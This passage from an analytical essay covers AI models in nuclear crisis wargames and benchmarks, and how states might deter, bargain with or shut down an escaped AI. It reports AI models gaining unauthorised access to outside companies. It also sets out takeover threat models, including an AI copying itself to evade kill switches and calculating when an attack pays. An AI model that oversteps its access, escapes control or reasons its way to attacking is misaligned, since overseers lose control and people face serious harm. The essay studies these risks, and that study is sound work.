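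The prompt for the first-strike scenario strongly encouraged the models to attack first. They were told that an opponent might launch within hours, that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act pre-emptively meant certain destruction. The game's rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that took the more forceful action. In one game with this scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another, Claude wrote in its reasoning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated.

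Payne included random accidents that could make a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model intended. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne still describes GPT as willing to launch an all-out attack. The objection is fair, though a government that ordered several nuclear strikes would already have taken an enormous risk.

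### A test with 380,000 answers

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising and gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend against escalating, or recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

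Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised that share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The country being advised made a bigger difference, with the share averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States.

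The gap between this test and Payne's games arises partly because the test's rate is per choice and Payne's is per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and two players made a choice on each turn. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear use. For 95 per cent of games to include one, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent. The rivalry, the deadlines and the rules probably explain the rest of the gap, although the two studies also used different models.

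The same model often gave different answers to the same question about escalation:

| Model | Questions on which all five answers matched | Questions that drew both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, so consistency does not imply caution. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether experts would be more consistent than the models or less willing to make threats. Their multiple-choice format also left out options that leaders would want, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

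### Why the models' behaviour still matters

Games played only by AI models are not good evidence about how presidents behave. An article in War on the Rocks calls it a "category error" to treat them as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people think. A model has no family in the target city and no voters to face. Its training text includes Cold War writing that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable, and Payne thinks the lack of human fear may also help explain the results. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and others gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

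The models matter because leaders may ask them for advice. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but such promises don't rule out advice from a model.

Inconsistent advice is easy to misuse. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time when asked a particular question. An official who wants support for a threat and asks three times has about an even chance of getting that recommendation at least once. A president who sees only that answer may take it for the model's firm conclusion. Showing the president all the answers would help, and so would using several models, provided they did not share the same bias.

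The worrying combination for a threatened state would be a cabinet that trusts its cyber weapons too much and a model that becomes more aggressive as a deadline approaches. In the game run by Schneider and colleagues, players restrained each other. One player acting as head of state complained of being "overruled and impeached" after pushing for a nuclear attack. A model could weaken that restraint by agreeing with the leader, or strengthen it by listing the ways an exploit might fail. The exercises described here tested people and models separately, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

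### What the exercises agree on

The exercises suggest that confidence is more dangerous than fear alone. The human players who used nuclear weapons all believed they could stop enemy commanders from giving orders, and RAND's participants became more aggressive when they thought AI gave a decisive advantage to whoever had it first. This shifts some of the concern from the threatened state to the adversary whose AI controls its infrastructure. It also strengthens the case for backup communications channels that a rival can see.

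The lack of real stakes could bias these results in either direction. Players might take more risks because nobody will die, or fewer because they don't feel the terror of an approaching attack and don't want their colleagues to remember them as the person who started a nuclear war. Real leaders would have more information and advisers, but they would also be tired, and some would fear for their lives.

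Scenario writers also settle questions that real cabinets would argue about. Schneider's players knew whether their command network had a flaw, and Payne's models were told that hesitation meant destruction. In a real crisis, intelligence services might disagree about whether an intruder was present.

A more revealing game would pit two teams against each other and have one team's command links start to fail. Some failures would be attacks and others ordinary faults, and the team would not know which. It could strike, wait for repairs at the risk of losing its remaining links, or negotiate with a rival that might be lying. Running the game many times, with and without AI advisers, would show how often people strike because of a fault, and whether they are more likely to wait if they have an extra working channel.

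## When the AI acts for no state

The opponents in most of those exercises were governments, which have cities and armies to lose. An AI that has escaped from its developers has neither. If such an AI controlled a state's critical infrastructure, could that state still deter it?

To deter the AI by threatening punishment, the state must be able to damage something the AI values, communicate with it, identify it, and convince it that it will be better off holding back. Making an attack likely to fail requires none of these, because a spare radio channel or a hand-operated valve helps against any attacker.

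### What the AI could lose

A threat can influence an AI that has no feelings if the AI pursues a goal and can predict what would set that goal back. The obvious thing to threaten is the computers it runs on.

A threat to destroy the AI is weaker if the AI has many copies. If it runs in 100 places and a state can destroy each copy with 95 per cent reliability, the chance of destroying every copy is about 0.6 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. The threat of losing any one copy may also do little to deter the AI if the others can pursue the same goal.

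Losing 95 copies out of 100 could still be a serious setback for an AI, because ambitious plans usually need a lot of computing. The most capable models need powerful chips, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to maintain them. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans own all the computers, so an AI needs something from people whatever its goal is. An AI that blacked out a country might also shut down its own machines there.

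Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that people could increase this leverage with a "dead hand" that would destroy resources the AI wanted if it seized power. Like a nuclear dead hand, it could go off by mistake.

This leverage lasts only while the AI needs people. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers an AI that can survive without human maintainers. A state would have much less to threaten such an AI with, so deterrence is more likely to work before an AI has its own power stations and factories.

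### Reaching the AI

A state could easily deliver a threat to an AI that reads the internet, but it might receive no answer, or an answer from an impostor. It would also need to know whether one copy of the AI could make promises on behalf of the others.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the same analysis of conflict applies to a single AI, a swarm of identical copies or an alliance of different systems. This seems too optimistic about promises, because a swarm or an alliance needs a way to make its members keep them. Goldstein suggests that AIs might punish disobedient members with cyberattacks, but outsiders could not easily tell whether this worked.

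### Knowing who attacked

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed its models' role only about ten days after the break-in, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (Tom's Hardware).

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside companies since April. A vendor had given the models internet access by mistake, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. In both cases the developer had records of what its models had done, which a government investigating an AI with no known developer would lack.

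RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, published in October 2025, tested how officials and analysts might respond to that uncertainty. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times, in two-hour sessions of ten to sixteen people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and one group was mostly junior analysts.

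In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through networks around the world and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

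Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly seek China's cooperation in these last two cases while mobilising against it.

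Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military command links and isolating data centres the attacker might have entered. But participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. A government that knew little about its opponent might therefore be more inclined to attack.

Many participants thought current American capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response to an AI that had spread so far might be almost impossible. In all four runs, they looked for ways to attack it, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted experts who could work out its motives and how to communicate with it. Because the AI stayed silent, the exercise could not test whether threats or offers would have changed its behaviour. The scenario also identified the attacker after a week, which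 a real investigation might fail to do.

### Why restraint has to pay

An AI has little reason to hold back if it expects people to shut it down anyway. Suppose the AI values a successful attack at 100, being left to run in peace at 60, and being shut down at 0. It thinks an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success and would otherwise lead to shutdown, so attacking is worth 30. If it is 90 per cent sure that people will shut it down even if it behaves well, restraint is worth only 6.

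Threatening to shut down an AI that attacks adds no deterrence here, because the AI already expects to be shut down if its attack fails. The state could deter it by making attacks succeed less than 6 per cent of the time, or by persuading it that the chance of shutdown after good behaviour is below 50 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein make the same argument about legal penalties. They model humans and a hostile AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

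Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would solve the problem, because people would lose something each time they honoured it and gain nothing in return, so the AI would have little reason to trust it. In one version of their game, people exploit the AI's work but treat it well enough that it prefers obeying to fighting. This result is fragile, since no such arrangement works if a lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, leaving people with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting it.

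One proposal is to give AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. A contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because the courts might not survive a breach, but courts could enforce thousands of small deals. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than the 5,000 a side would get by attacking alone. An AI that owned property could also lose it in court, so legal penalties could begin to deter it.

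The argument depends on both sides expecting to trade for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving less weight to later gains) and suggest that including it would usually just increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the expected value of all future trade is only 3,000. On their figures, the argument holds only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent, though the limit would be higher if each deal were worth more.

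Trust matters even if trade is worth more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If future trade is worth 6,000, each side should choose to trade only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, each side needs to be only about 17 per cent sure.

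Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings may not apply to AIs, which, unlike people, could copy themselves or become far more capable within a year.

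A government would probably have to grant these rights before a crisis. Granting them to an AI that already controlled its power grid would reward the takeover, and other AIs might learn to try the same.

### Bargaining with an AI

Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of why states fight to a war between humans and AI. One obstacle to a settlement is that both sides may expect to win. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100, and war would destroy 20 and leave the winner with the remaining 80. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 from war (70 per cent of 80). No split of the 100 can give both sides that much.

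Such overconfidence is especially likely with AI. There are no past wars against AI to learn from, tests measure its abilities poorly, and even its developers cannot fully explain how it makes decisions. People who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they are certain to win.

An AI's growing power also makes agreement harder. The AI could improve suddenly, through more computing power or by redesigning itself, and then demand better terms. People who foresee this may attack early, and the AI may attack first if it expects them to. Even a compromise can shift power, because accepting an off-switch weakens the AI in every later negotiation, while letting the AI improve itself weakens the people negotiating with it.

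Trading with an AI does not rule out a later attack. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that has made 1,000 profitable deals still compares the value of future trade with the value of attacking now. It might trade peacefully while it is weak and attack once it no longer needs anything from people.

If a war began, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Countries at war often observe limits that both sides can recognise, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, partly because each can retaliate in kind. An AI may have no cities or civilians to retaliate against, and its data centres may be in human cities.

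Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for military actions. A state could announce in advance which computing cluster it would destroy for each city the AI attacked. Such a list could work while the AI depended on a few large clusters, but destroying them might also cut off services that people needed. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, but an AI that had already spread across the world would have little reason to gather in one place where people could bomb it.

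A state may not know the AI's goals, which makes it hard to decide what to offer. The state could still offer electricity or computing time, since almost any goal requires them. But an AI that could finish its task in a week would gain little from years of trade, and threats of punishment would do little to deter one that did not need to survive afterwards.

Goldstein's analysis covers AIs with roughly human-level power and excludes much stronger ones. A LessWrong commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war* objected that AI doom might resemble a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. A threatened state would have to stop such an AI before it became that powerful.

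### Drastic measures against a rogue AI

Vermeer examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and on a global scale, against an AI that had spread across the world and threatened humanity. The paper finds no reliable option:

| Measure | Harm to the state using it | Chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Severe damage to power and communications, and possibly nuclear retaliation | Very uncertain, because buildings partly shield computers |
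| Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Most websites and services become unreachable after about a day | Doubtful, because an AI could use the numerical addresses |
| Making the largest network operators stop routing traffic | Almost the whole internet becomes unreachable | Doubtful, because many operators are abroad and an AI might find other routes |
| Cutting major exchange points and undersea cables | Severe disruption, with some regions cut off | Could slow the AI but not stop all traffic |
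| Releasing software that hunts the AI or uses up its computing power | Less direct damage, but the software might escape control | Perhaps the best of these options, but speculative |

The electromagnetic pulse is the worst of these for a nuclear-armed state. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, so the data centres might survive while the power grid failed. To other governments, the explosions would look like a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

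Shutting down the internet is less destructive but would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from every infected computer without using the internet to coordinate. The domain name system is the part of the internet that an AI needs least, but it is the easiest to shut down because 12 organisations run its 13 root servers and nine of those organisations have headquarters in the United States.

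Hunting software has one clear advantage over a rogue AI, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the AI had to steal computing power. But software independent enough to defeat the AI might be hard to control, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it lose.

A rough calculation shows how likely a measure must be to work before it is worth using. Suppose that losing control to the AI would do 800 units of harm, as conceding did in the earlier model. A pulse that does 600 units of harm is worthwhile only if its chance of working exceeds 75 per cent, while an internet shutdown that does 100 needs a chance above 12.5 per cent. If the government is only 50 per cent sure that the AI is that dangerous, the shutdown needs a chance above 25 per cent and the pulse is never worthwhile.

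The same costs affect deterrence. A state can credibly threaten to cut power to one data centre, but not to wreck the whole grid, because it would suffer too. Vermeer leaves local measures out of the analysis but thinks they would be better wherever a state can identify specific targets. Governments could also coordinate local measures with other countries if they planned ahead.

AI companies are building emergency shutdown systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the leading companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. A switch on a company's servers would not affect copies elsewhere, and an AI that expected the switch to be used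 would have a reason to copy itself early.

### When states blame each other

An AI that acts for no state could start a war between two states without using a weapon against either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats war and losing control of AI as separate dangers of a race between the United States and China. Losing control of an AI could lead to war if each country mistook the escaped AI for the other's weapon.

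Suppose an AI enters American and Chinese command networks during a dispute over Taiwan. The American government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China is responsible and a 20 per cent chance that the AI is out of control. Its confidence that China is responsible is above the 75 per cent required for a strike in the earlier model, but striking immediately could still be a mistake if the United States would probably be able to strike later.

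Evidence that China had been hit too could change this judgement. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would leave visible damage in China 90 per cent of the time, while a Chinese attack would do so only 20 per cent of the time, by accident or as deception. The probability the Americans assign to a Chinese attack would then fall to about 47 per cent if they saw such damage and rise to about 97 per cent if they saw none.

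China would have good reason to hide the damage, because revealing it might show that its nuclear forces were vulnerable. But hiding it would make China look guilty. The United States would have the same reason for secrecy, so each government could become almost certain that the other had attacked.

Military precautions could make the crisis worse. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting it. If the United States moved forces towards Taiwan for that purpose, China might take this as confirmation that the cyberattack was the first stage of an American war plan.

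The country where the AI originated might be able to clear up the mistake, but it would have to admit that software from one of its laboratories had entered a rival's command network. The rival might dismiss this as an excuse. In a case where no war was at stake, OpenAI took about ten days to confirm its models' role to another company. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces might not wait that long.

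Participants in all four runs of the exercise wanted the United States to set up a back channel with China in advance for this kind of emergency. Each government could use it to send the other samples of the intruding software and records of the software's actions, and experts on each side could compare these with what they had found on their own networks.
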